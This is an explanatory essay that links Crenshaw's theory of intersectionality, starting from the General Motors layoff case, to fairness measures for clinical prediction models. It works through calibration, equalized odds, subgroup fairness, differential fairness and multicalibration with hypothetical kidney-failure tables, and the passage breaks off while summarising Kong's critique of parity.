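# Intersectionality and algorithmic bias in health research: the theory, the tools and the gap between them

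## What intersectionality says and how a clinical model's errors are counted

Intersectionality is the theory that systems of disadvantage such as racism and sexism act together and produce experiences that neither explains alone. It comes from Black feminist scholarship in the United States, and the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named it in 1989. Researchers who build and test statistical models for hospitals have since adopted it, mostly to check whether a model that works for women and for Black patients also works for Black women.

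### The General Motors case

Crenshaw developed the argument from court rulings, chiefly one against five Black women who sued General Motors in 1975 over layoffs at its St. Louis assembly plant. Under the union contract, the company laid off its newest workers first. The women argued that this rule perpetuated past discrimination, because a woman the company would not have hired in 1965 could not have built up the seniority to keep her job in 1974.

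The Eighth Circuit set out the largely undisputed facts on appeal in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. Other women worked in the cushion room, which made seats and upholstery, but none of them were Black. General Motors conceded that it had kept women off most assembly-line work until May 1970, and cited state limits on women's working hours. It then hired 6 Black women for production in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974 a recession cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378. The layoffs reached workers hired after 24 May 1968, including every Black woman except the janitor.

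In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc.* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled that the women could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination "but not a combination of both". The sex claim failed in part because General Motors had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The judge wanted to merge the race claim with another suit against the firm, and dismissed the claim when that proved impossible. Crenshaw (1989) recounts in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* that he also feared the creation of many new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

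An invented firm shows what such reasoning can miss. It receives 1,000 applications and makes 300 hires; each cell gives hires out of applicants.

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 of 20 | 60 of 180 | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| White | 60 of 180 | 180 of 620 | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| All | 60 of 200 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

In this example, the firm hires women and men at the same rate, and Black and white applicants at the same rate, yet it rejects every Black woman who applies. Checking race and sex separately misses this because Black women are only a tenth of the female applicants and a tenth of the Black applicants, and slightly higher rates for white women and Black men make up the difference. General Motors' hiring was far less balanced than this. The trial court relied on the much weaker fact that the company had hired some women.

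On appeal, the Eighth Circuit did not fully accept the trial court's reasoning. After two new Supreme Court decisions, it upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent part of the case back. Crenshaw also acknowledges that other courts had held that the law protects Black women as Black women. She was criticizing a way of thinking that she found well beyond this one judgment.

### The theory's central claim

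Crenshaw called that way of thinking a single-axis framework. It treats disadvantage as a matter of either race or sex, and so takes Black men as the typical victims of racism and white women as the typical victims of sexism. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, the courts refused to let a Black woman represent all women at the firm because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. That left her with statistics on Black women alone, and there were so few Black women that promoting two of them would have brought the firm up to the expected number. In *Payne v. Travenol*, the court let two Black women represent other Black women but not Black men. It found extensive race discrimination at the plant but withheld the remedy from the men.

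Black women thus lost in one court because the judge saw nothing distinct in their position, and in others because judges thought it too distinct. Crenshaw admits that objecting to both kinds of ruling looks inconsistent, and she answers with the image that gave the theory its name. Traffic enters an intersection from several directions, and a person standing there can be hit from one direction or several at once. Similarly, a Black woman may face the discrimination that white women face, the discrimination that Black men face, or both together, and sometimes she faces discrimination specific to Black women. Crenshaw therefore describes the intersectional experience as "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", a claim that epidemiologists later tried to test as additive or multiplicative interaction.

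Crenshaw uses a second image to describe remedies. Disadvantaged people stand on one another's shoulders in a basement, with those who carry the most burdens at the bottom. A hatch in the ceiling opens for those who can say that only one burden keeps them from the floor above, so the people who climb through are those who were already near the top.

The idea of intersectionality predates the term. In 1851 Sojourner Truth, a formerly enslaved woman, asked a women's rights conference in Ohio "ain't I a woman?", answering hecklers who called women too frail for politics. Frances Beal's essay "Double Jeopardy" (1969) described patriarchy in the Black Power movement and racism in the white women's movement. *We are mothers, sisters, and lovers too*, a study of young Black women's sexual health, counts the essay among the theory's roots. In 1977 the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black lesbian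 feminists, declared that "the major systems of oppression are interlocking". The nursing paper *Thinking Care Through Intersectionality* cautions that any such list is selective, because the idea grew out of many movements at once. Later writers widened it to class, sexuality, disability, nation and age. Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge, in *Intersectionality Revisited*, organise it around six themes, including power relations and social justice.

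### A clinical prediction model and its confusion table

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's chance of some outcome from facts such as age, blood pressure and test results. One example is SCORE2, which European doctors use to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025, *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*).

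A hypothetical hospital wants to treat patients early if they are heading for kidney failure. Its model gives each patient a predicted risk of either 60% or 10% and flags everyone at 60%. The hospital first runs the model silently, so that the flags don't affect treatment, and later compares the predictions with what happened to the patients. The confusion table below shows the results for 1,000 patients in group A.

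| | Flagged (predicted risk 60%) | Not flagged (predicted risk 10%) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys failed | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Kidneys did not fail | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four quantities follow from it.

- The selection rate is the share of all patients whom the model flags: 200 of 1,000, or 20%.
- The true positive rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags: 120 of 200, or 60%. The other 40% is the false negative rate.
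- The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags: 80 of 800, or 10%.
- Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. Of the 200 patients at 60%, 120 had kidney failure, which is 60%; of the 800 at 10%, 80 did, which is 10%. The model is perfectly calibrated.

The two kinds of error harm patients differently. A false negative is a missed case, which leaves the patient without early treatment. A false positive leads to needless tests, and Chakradeo and colleagues add that frequent false alarms can lead clinicians to overlook real ones. Poor calibration also harms patients. They cite a diabetes score, the Framingham Offspring Risk Score, that overestimated risk for white Americans and underestimated it for Black Americans, so patients with the same score had different actual risks depending on their race.

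To check fairness, an analyst redraws the table for each group. Race, sex, age and disability are protected attributes, which are characteristics on which unequal treatment is a concern. A single-axis audit compares groups defined by one such attribute at a time, while an intersectional audit compares intersectional groups, which are defined by two or more, such as Black women. The gap on any measure is the highest group's value minus the lowest.

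### Three measures of fairness

Suppose that kidney failure is more common in the hospital's group B, and that the model is perfectly calibrated there too.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kidneys failed | 200 | 300 |
| Flagged | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged, and kidneys failed | 120 | 240 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 23% |
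| Kidney failure among the flagged | 60% | 60% |
| Kidney failure among the rest | 10% | 10% |

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, and this model fails it by 20 points. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes two objections to the measure. First, a hospital could satisfy it by flagging the sickest patients in one group and the same percentage of the other group at random. Second, a flawless model would violate it, because flagging exactly the patients whose kidneys were going to fail would mean selecting 20% of group A and 30% of group B.

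Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives. Equalized odds requires equal true positive and false positive rates across groups. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. Its name comes from cases such as lending, where people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. At the hospital, patients whose kidneys will fail should have the same chance of early treatment. A flawless model passes both tests. The hospital's model fails both, to the disadvantage of group A, whose sick patients it misses twice as often.

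Health researchers mostly use measures of this family. According to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, equal opportunity and equalized odds are the usual choices in clinical prediction. All 35 studies in the systematic review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* evaluated their corrections by comparing groups, and nine used measures of the demographic-parity type.

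### Why calibration and equal error rates collide

The hospital might try to repair the model by equalizing the two groups' error rates. The model ranks patients more finely than its two risk levels show, so the developers could raise the cutoff for group B until its error rates matched group A's, with fewer false alarms but more missed cases. The model would then flag 180 (60%) of the 300 patients in group B who will develop kidney failure and 70 (10%) of the other 700. Of the 250 flagged patients, 180 (72%) would develop kidney failure, as would 120 (16%) of the 750 unflagged patients. The labels would still give these risks as 60% and 10%, so the model would no longer be calibrated for group B, and a doctor who trusted the labels would underestimate the risk to every patient in that group.

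A better adjustment would not avoid this. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains why, using a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both were right because the two groups in the data reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

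Write p for the share of a group that has the outcome, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who have it. Among the flagged, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. The same ratio equals the false positive rate times (1 − p), divided by the true positive rate times p. Setting the two equal gives

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate.

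In group A, the false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.60, or 10%. In group B, the first factor rises to 0.43. If the share of flagged patients who need treatment must stay at 60%, the developers cannot match both of group A's rates in group B. They can match the true positive rate of 60% and accept a false positive rate of 17%, or hold the false positive rate at 10% and find only 35% of the patients who need treatment.

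Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel theorem for scores with any number of levels, and gave medical testing as one example of where it matters. They compared average scores instead of flags. Among people with the outcome, the average predicted risk should be the same in each group, and likewise among people without it. A calibrated score can meet both conditions only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups. Demographic parity doesn't avoid the problem, since *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites proofs that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict.

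There is a narrow exception. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) requires the score to be calibrated but requires equal error rates only for the yes-or-no decision based on it. The hospital could change group B's scores to the true frequencies, 72% and 16%, and flag everyone above 50%. The score would then be calibrated in both groups, and the error rates would be equal. But a flag would mean a 72% risk in group B and a 60% risk in the other group, and the method works only if the data are informative enough to reach such error rates.

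*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows that, for a model calibrated across all patients, a weighted sum of miscalibration within groups and imbalance in average scores equals the model's mean squared error times the difference between a group's share of the people with the outcome and its share of those without. For the hospital's original model, this total is 0.135 × 0.133, or 0.018. Because that model is calibrated in each group, the whole total comes from the imbalance in average scores. A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can only shift unfairness between miscalibration and imbalance, whereas a more accurate model reduces the total.

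Someone therefore has to choose a criterion, and the sensible choice depends on the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and calibration for a score that a physician reads against a single threshold. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, also tie the choice to the clinical application, and concentrate on calibration in their own work.

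All these measures use only three facts about each patient: group, prediction and recorded outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious and prove that they can give identical figures for situations that have different causes and that people might judge quite differently. The recorded outcome may also mislead. Chakradeo and colleagues describe an American algorithm that used healthcare costs as a proxy for need, and so rated Black patients healthier than white patients who were equally ill. A confusion table that used costs as the outcome could have shown no sign of this error.

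An analyst can easily add a row for Black women to any of these tables, and the invented firm shows why it is worthwhile. But Crenshaw argued that exclusion cannot be ended "simply by including Black women within an already established analytical structure". Turcios, Smith and Boyd (2025), in *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines*, complain that as the theory spread, many people who used it kept its focus on combined identities but dropped its concern with power and social justice. What would it take to apply the theory to a model like the hospital's?

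## The view that a model should work well for every intersectional group

According to the subgroup view, the hospital should make a separate confusion table for Black women, Black men and every other intersectional group, and keep improving the model until it works well for all of them. This view treats intersectionality as a standard for the model's performance, and much of the machine-learning research on intersectionality takes it for granted.

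The best argument for this view is practical. People who disagree about the causes of racism can still agree on a count of missed patients. If the hospital learns that its model missed 50 of the 100 Black women whose kidneys failed, but only 10 of the 100 Black men, it can look for the reason, change the model and count again. Outsiders can count too, because an audit needs only the model's outputs and the right answers. The women who sued General Motors wanted a court to look at the record of Black women in particular, and the subgroup view makes that check routine.

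### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an outside audit of this kind, made the idea familiar in machine learning. The researchers tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a photographed face as male or female. Existing test collections included too few darker-skinned women to be much help. In one issued by the US government, they were only 4.4% of the people. The researchers therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's final skin type on a six-point scale, and the study classed the three darkest types as darker. The table gives the error rates.

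| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Single-axis audits already showed error rates 8 to 21 points higher for women than for men, and 12 to 19 points higher for darker faces than for lighter ones. The intersectional results show that the gap between women and men was much larger among darker faces. In Microsoft's software, the gap was 14.8 points among darker faces and 1.7 points among lighter ones, and the other two products show the same pattern. Poor photographs cannot fully explain this, because the South African portraits were consistent in quality and all of Microsoft's errors on them were for darker women.

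In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) instead emphasize that the intersectional disparity exceeded the sum of the two single-axis disparities. The difference is small (34.4 points against 33.9 for IBM) and is weak evidence that race and gender interact, because with four groups of equal size, the two single-axis gaps always add up to exactly the gap between darker women and lighter men.

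*Gender Shades* tested software that classified faces, but Buolamwini and Gebru also considered medicine. They pointed out that measuring how well automated skin-cancer detection worked on different skin types required test images labelled by skin type.

### A model that passes every single-axis audit

Single-axis audits can also miss a problem completely, as they would at the invented firm. Suppose the hospital retrains its kidney model and tests it on 2,000 patients, 500 in each of four groups. The model now estimates each patient's risk as either 70% or 7.5%, and flags the patients at 70%.

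| | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Kidneys failed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged, and kidneys failed | 50 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| True positive rate | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Kidney failure among the flagged | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Kidney failure among the rest | 12.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 12.5% |

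The model finds 140 of the 200 women whose kidneys failed and 140 of the 200 men. It also finds 140 of the 200 Black patients and 140 of the 200 white patients. The true positive rate is therefore 70% for each sex and each race, so every single-axis gap is zero, but the intersectional gap is 40 points. Calibration also shows no gap on either axis. Of the women the model put at 70% risk, 70% had kidney failure, and the same is true of men, Black patients and white patients.

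In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this pattern after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. Their example is more extreme, a model that selects every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. The pattern can also arise unintentionally, and they found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. Correcting a model for one attribute at a time may not help. According to the review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments showed that models corrected with common methods often passed single-attribute checks but still had large violations in intersectional groups.

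The four groups here are equally large, so small numbers do not explain the problem, although they did at the firm. Good results for two groups cancel out poor results for the other two. Results are as poor for white men as for Black women, and the formal definitions below treat the two shortfalls alike.

### Subgroup fairness and the game that enforces it

The hospital can check every group if there are only four, but ten yes-or-no attributes divide patients into 1,024 groups. This multiplication of groups worried the judge in the General Motors case. The hospital also can't demand equal results for every conceivable set of patients, because any imperfect model fails the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore define the groups in advance by simple rules about protected attributes, such as every combination of race, sex and age band.

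They then multiply two numbers for each group: the distance between the group's rate and the rate for everyone, and a weight for the group's size. They spell this out for selection rates and false positive rates, and note that missed cases work the same way. For true positive rates, a model satisfies subgroup fairness at level γ if, for every group,

(share of all patients who are in the group and have the outcome) × |overall true positive rate − group's true positive rate| ≤ γ.

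For Black women at the hospital, this is 100/2,000 × |0.70 − 0.50|, or 0.01. At the overall rate, the model would have found 70 of the 100. It found 50, and the 20 extra misses are 1% of the 2,000 patients. Each of the other three groups also scores 0.01, two of them because their rates are above the overall rate, so the model passes if γ is 0.02 and fails if γ is 0.005. A group a tenth as large with the same 20-point shortfall would score only about 0.001. Critics object that weighting by group size lowers the standard for small groups.

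Checking thousands of groups one by one is slow, so Kearns and colleagues turn the audit into a prediction problem. If the model treats some group differently, knowing who belongs to that group helps predict the model's decisions. An auditor can take the patients with the outcome and train a second model to predict the first one's flags from protected attributes alone. Any success suggests that the first model flags some group at an unusual rate. The researchers prove that auditing is essentially as hard as this kind of learning. Under standard assumptions, no method can always do it quickly, but ordinary methods often do.

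Ordinary methods can also miss bias against a combination of attributes, the pattern that motivated the work. The auditor in the researchers' experiment was a linear regression. At the hospital, a regression with one column for race and one for sex would find nothing, because the figure is 70% for every race and for each sex. It would need a third column for the combination. Němeček and colleagues avoid this problem with mixed-integer optimization, a search technique that always finds the worst-treated combination of attribute values if it runs to the end. Its running time can grow exponentially, though the software for such searches has been getting about 22% faster each year even without better hardware.

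To correct a model, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two programs, the Learner and the Auditor.

1. The Learner trains a model to make as few errors as possible. At the hospital, this might be the model in the table.
2. The Auditor searches for the group with the largest violation. All four are tied here, so it might return Black women.
3. If the violation exceeds γ, the Learner trains a new model with an added penalty for that violation.
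4. If the new model neglects Black men, the Auditor returns them in the next round, and the game goes on.

Each program responds to the average of the other's past moves, and the result is a random mixture of all the Learner's models. If both programs could solve their tasks perfectly, one version of the game would provably get close to the lowest error possible under the limit γ in a manageable number of rounds. The researchers ran a simpler version, which is certain to get there eventually but has no such guarantee on the number of rounds.

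The researchers tested the method on 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime and comparing false positive rates across groups built from 18 attributes, most of them about race. The game produced a range of models, from one with 12% error and a fairness violation of 0.025 to one with 21% error and no violation. Labeling every community low-crime gives about 30% error, so the model with no violation kept only half of the most accurate model's improvement over that rule. These figures come from the training data, so they do not show how fair the models would be for new communities.

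A hospital might object to a random mixture of models because it could give two identical patients different answers. Němeček and colleagues instead train a single interpretable model. Their solver produces a model, a search finds the group it treats worst, and the solver must then keep within a limit for that group. Fewer than ten such limits are often enough.

Neither approach prevents the overall level of care from falling. Subgroup fairness limits only how far each group's result can be from the average, so the hospital could satisfy it by finding 50 of every 100 patients in each of the four groups. This would miss 80 more people and help no one. A model that flagged no patients would also satisfy subgroup fairness.

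### Differential fairness

Differential fairness compares groups directly with one another and ignores their size. James Foulds and colleagues adapted it from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect what a system reveals. As Islam, Keya and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Fairness*, state it, a model is ε-differentially fair if, for every possible outcome and every pair of intersectional groups,

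e^(−ε) ≤ (probability of the outcome in one group) / (probability in the other) ≤ e^ε.

An ε of zero means that the rate of each outcome is the same in every group. The hospital's model meets this standard because it flags exactly 20% of each group. In this form, the definition amounts to demographic parity for intersectional groups and has the same weakness.

The hospital can adapt the definition by applying it only to patients whose kidneys failed. Among these patients, the model flags 90% of Black men and 50% of Black women, a ratio of 1.8, which gives an ε of ln 1.8, or 0.59. But the definition covers every outcome, including not being flagged. The model misses 50% of Black women and 10% of Black men, a ratio of 5, so the ε for the whole model is ln 5, or 1.61.

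Comparing groups by ratio is a strict test when the rates are small. If a model found 99% of the patients in one group and 97% in another, the gap would be only two percentage points, but ε would be 1.10 because the model would miss three times the share of patients in the second group. Whether that is too strict depends on whether one considers all the patients or only those the model misses.

A limit on the ratio between intersectional groups' rates also holds for each single axis, such as gender or race. The rate for women is an average of the rates for Black women and white women, so women and men cannot differ by a larger ratio than the most unequal intersectional groups do. But a model can meet the limit on every single axis and still exceed it at the intersections, as the hospital's model does. In economic terms, the formula also means that no group can expect more than e^ε times the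 benefit another group gets, provided that a flag is worth the same to everyone and going without one is worth nothing.

Very small groups are a problem for this measure. The invented firm hired no Black women, so the ratio between another group's rate and theirs is infinite and no ε is large enough. Foulds and colleagues handle this with smoothing, which in effect adds a few imaginary people to every group. Němeček and colleagues object that with many attributes, the amount of smoothing determines the result, which makes the measure uninformative.

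### Multicalibration

A doctor who sees a predicted risk of 70% may care most about whether the figure is right for the patient in the room. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a definition of fairness based on this concern in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, which they wrote independently of Kearns's group and published in the same month. They pointed out that a model can be calibrated for a group and still discriminate against some of its members. For example, a bank could give every member of a community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The scores would be calibrated for that community, but they would harm the members who were sure to repay.

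Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated, within a tolerance α, for every group in a chosen collection and at every level of predicted risk. The groups may overlap, so a Black woman belongs to the groups for women, Black patients and Black women. *Fair Risk Control* (2024) describes methods that allow this overlap as a second generation of fairness research, after earlier work on separate groups.

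The hospital's model is calibrated for women, men, Black patients and white patients, but for none of the four intersectional groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm would correct it as follows.

1. Start with a prediction for each patient. The basic version starts everyone at 50%, but the hospital can start from its existing scores.
2. Within each group, sort patients into bins by their current prediction, and skip bins with too few patients.
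3. In each bin, compare the average prediction with the observed frequency of the outcome.
4. If they differ by more than the tolerance, shift every prediction in the bin by the difference.
5. Go through the groups again until no bin needs a shift, then give everyone in a bin the same average prediction.

Suppose the tolerance is six points. Flagged Black women have a prediction of 70% but a frequency of 50%, so the algorithm changes their prediction to 50%. It also sets the prediction to 50% for flagged white men, and to 90% for flagged Black men and flagged white women. The predictions for unflagged patients are only five points off, so they stay at 7.5% and the algorithm stops. The model's mean squared error falls from 0.0975 to 0.0895.

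When groups overlap, shifting the predictions for one can spoil the calibration of another, so the algorithm has to return to groups it has already corrected. It still stops eventually, because every shift brings the predictions closer to the true risks by at least a fixed amount. Step 3 needs care with real patients, because the bins depend on earlier shifts and repeated checks against the same data would gradually fit the model to chance patterns. To limit this, the researchers borrow a technique from differential privacy that often reveals only whether a prediction is close enough. By their formula, the number of patients needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but halving the tolerance requires about 45 times as many patients, and halving the size of the smallest group requires almost 3 times as many.

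Multicalibration is attractive mainly because it need not make a model less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated model can come within 6α of the best model in any chosen set, measured by mean squared error, where α is the tolerance for calibration error. That margin is 0.06 at a tolerance of one percentage point and 0.36 at six. Predicting 50% for everyone is never more than 0.25 from the true risks on this measure, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at six points. Results on real data vary. *MCGrad* (2025) compares a newer method with the original algorithm. On American employment data, the original algorithm cut calibration error from 0.0162 to 0.0031, and the newer method cut it to 0.0010. On a survey of medical spending, the original algorithm slightly increased calibration error, from 0.0157 to 0.0166, and made the predictions less accurate.

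Multicalibration does not close the gap in true positive rates. The algorithm moved the scores of all the flagged Black women together, so if the hospital flags everyone at 50% or more, it flags the same people as before and still misses half of the Black women whose kidneys will fail. If it flags only patients above 60%, it no longer flags any Black women or white men, and the gap grows from 40 points to 90. The new scores are calibrated, but they still do a poor job of separating the Black women whose kidneys will fail from those whose kidneys won't.

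A model can stay calibrated while having equal rates of one kind of error across groups, but Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) show in *On Fairness and Calibration* that any method of achieving this is no better than randomizing some of an existing model's predictions.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal error rates are not always a fault. Suppose a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain each day and another city 20%, and it rains on eight days out of ten in the first and two out of ten in the second. The forecasts were accurate, yet on days that stayed dry, the first city had been given a much higher chance of rain than the second. The researchers make the same point about Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Lowering that group's predicted risk to even out the false positives would be a mistake, and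 so would predicting from ancestry alone.

The example does less to excuse the hospital, because kidney failure is equally common in all four groups there. A richer collection of groups would help, and multicalibration allows one because the groups can depend on clinical facts as well as protected attributes. Suppose that 50 of the 400 unflagged Black women have protein in their urine and that 40 of those 50 go on to kidney failure. If "Black women with protein in their urine" is in the collection, the algorithm finds that their predicted risk is 7.5% while their actual rate of kidney failure is 80%, and it raises the prediction. The hospital then flags these women, and the true positive rate for Black women rises from 50% to 90%. This works only if someone recorded the test result and the group is large enough to check.

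### Proportional multicalibration

A fixed tolerance in percentage points is loose for people at low risk. If the tolerance is six points and the outcome affects 3% of a group, a model could give everyone in that group a risk of zero and still be within it. La Cava, Lett and Wan (2023), in *Fair admission risk prediction with proportional multicalibration*, point out that a multicalibrated model can therefore have larger errors relative to the true risk in groups where the outcome is rare. Doctors who notice may come to trust the model for some groups but not others.

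Their proportional multicalibration limits the error as a percentage. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) expresses this by dividing each error by the predicted risk. In the hospital's original scores, the error for flagged Black women was 20 points on a prediction of 70%, or 29%. For unflagged Black men it was 5 points on a prediction of 7.5%, or 67%. The six-point tolerance allowed the second error, although it was proportionally larger. A proportional limit of 10% would catch both. Predictions would move to 2.5% for unflagged Black men and white women and to 12.5% for unflagged Black women and white men, and the mean squared error would fall further, to 0.0875.

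La Cava and colleagues prove that meeting their criterion also limits ordinary multicalibration error and how much the real risk at a given score can vary between groups. At the hospital, a score of 7.5% meant a real risk of 12.5% for a Black woman and 2.5% for a Black man.

The criterion works poorly when the predicted risk is near zero, because a trivial error can then be a huge percentage. *Measuring multi-calibration* describes a remedy, which is to add a small constant to the predicted risk before dividing. A shortage of cases is harder to fix. Among 400 unflagged Black men the hospital expects 10 cases of kidney failure, and chance alone will typically move that number up or down by about 3, so no test on those 400 men can establish that the model is within 10%. Like multicalibration, the proportional version also leaves the gap in true positive rates unchanged unless the new scores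 change who gets a flag.

### What the definitions take as given

An audit for any of these definitions has to sort patients into groups, but hospitals may not have recorded the necessary information. In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) use proxies, which estimate a patient's group from other information. They calculate how badly calibrated a model could be in the true groups, given the proxies' error rates, and then adjust the model to reduce that worst case. For CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, they report an error rate of 2.0% for the proxy that identifies Black women and 6.7% for the one that identifies white men. If Black women are only a few percent of the patients, however, errors on 2.0% of all patients could amount to a large part of the group.

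Like simpler fairness measures, these definitions treat the recorded outcome as true. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say plainly that multicalibration does not address unfair data. Islam and colleagues' guarantee applies to the model's output and no longer holds once a judge or doctor weighs that output against other information. They suggest measuring the person and the model together, although their training method cannot correct the person's judgment.

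Islam and colleagues also answer a more basic objection from the philosopher Youjin Kong, who had argued that definitions of fairness built on parity between groups put too little emphasis on the structural oppression central to intersectionality, and may do too little to correct it. They "broadly agree", but defend parity as a starting point and leave to future work a definition that would correct for injustice beyond parity.

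## The view that intersectionality is an analysis of power

Suppose the hospital follows the subgroup view in full and retrains its kidney model until it flags 80 of every 100 patients whose kidneys will fail, in each of the four groups. A flag helps only if the patient then sees a specialist in time. Among flagged patients, 90% of white men do, but only 40% of Black women do, because the clinic opens on weekday mornings and many of the women would lose a day's pay by going. Early treatment therefore reaches 72 of every 100 white men who need it and 32 of every 100 Black women, a gap of 40 points, even though the model's true positive rate is the same for both groups.

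Retraining did help. The old model flagged 50 of the 100 Black women, and 20 of those 50 got early treatment. But if the hospital had kept the old model and opened the clinic in the evenings, so that flagged Black women got there as often as flagged white men, 45 would have been treated early.

According to the structural view, using intersectionality means examining and changing the power relations around a model. The General Motors case fits this reading well. The company applied its seniority rule without error, and the rule carried the effects of past hiring into the layoffs. Counting the layoffs by group would have revealed the harm, but the company would have had to change the rule to end it.

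People who hold this view think clinical models are usually in the same position. Racism and sexism affect who falls ill, whose symptoms doctors believe, which outcome developers decide to predict and what happens to a patient after the model flags them. A team that adjusts only the model leaves all of this in place, and the hospital may stop looking for these problems after a good audit result.

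### The six core ideas

The structural view takes its terms from Collins and Bilge's six themes. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) explains what each theme could mean for AI research. All six also apply to medicine.

On this view, people and institutions produce social inequality. Kidney failure was more common in the hospital's group B than in group A, and every measure of fairness took that difference as given. The proof that calibration and equal error rates conflict also assumes such a difference. Researchers doing a structural analysis ask where the difference came from. Perhaps doctors diagnosed high blood pressure later in group B, or its members lived further from a clinic. *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?* (Ghassemi and Nsoesie, 2022) links the complexity of healthcare data to a long history of discrimination.

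Power works in four domains, which Collins calls structural, disciplinary, cultural and interpersonal. For a woman with failing kidneys, these might be insurance law, the hospital's referral rules, a common belief that patients like her don't follow treatment, and the ten minutes she spends with a doctor. Developers also have power. Whoever chose to have the American algorithm predict healthcare costs in effect classed patients who had received little care as healthy.

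Relationality means studying social categories, and the systems behind them, through their connections. *Intersectionality in Mental Health Care*, by Wang, Maslej and Sikstrom, presents a tutorial on auditing that uses the misdiagnosis of schizophrenia in Black men as its central example. A doctor who misjudges a Black man may be acting on a stereotype specific to Black men, which cannot be derived by combining a stereotype about men with one about Black people.

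Social context matters because a category's meaning changes with time and place. *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* (Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues, 2025) cites a scholar whose gender was most salient in religious settings in Egypt, while her race and precarious position became more prominent in the United Kingdom. Likewise, patients recorded as "Black" at a hospital in Alabama and at one in London have different histories and different access to care, so a model that works for Black women at one hospital may fail them at the other.

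Collins and Bilge call intersectionality complex partly because the other five ideas depend on one another, and they deny that anyone can write a "crisp instruction manual" for applying them. AI researchers often use "complexity" more narrowly, to mean a large number of groups. Mirsch and colleagues mention COVID-19 surveillance data that omitted trans and non-binary categories. Subdividing those records could not have shown how trans and non-binary patients fared. That required changing the data collection form, preferably after asking trans and non-binary people how to change it.

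The last idea, social justice, requires analysis to lead to action. A hospital that publishes its low true positive rate for Black women has made a start, but it still has to act on the finding, for example by opening the evening clinic.

### Kong's case against parity as the goal

In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, Kong (2022) argues that the subgroup view misunderstands both intersectionality and fairness.

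1. Most machine-learning research equates intersectional fairness with parity, meaning that some statistic is about equal across intersectional groups.
2. Intersectionality is mainly about oppression. Black women suffer harm because of racism and sexism, and being Black and being a woman do not cause it in themselves.
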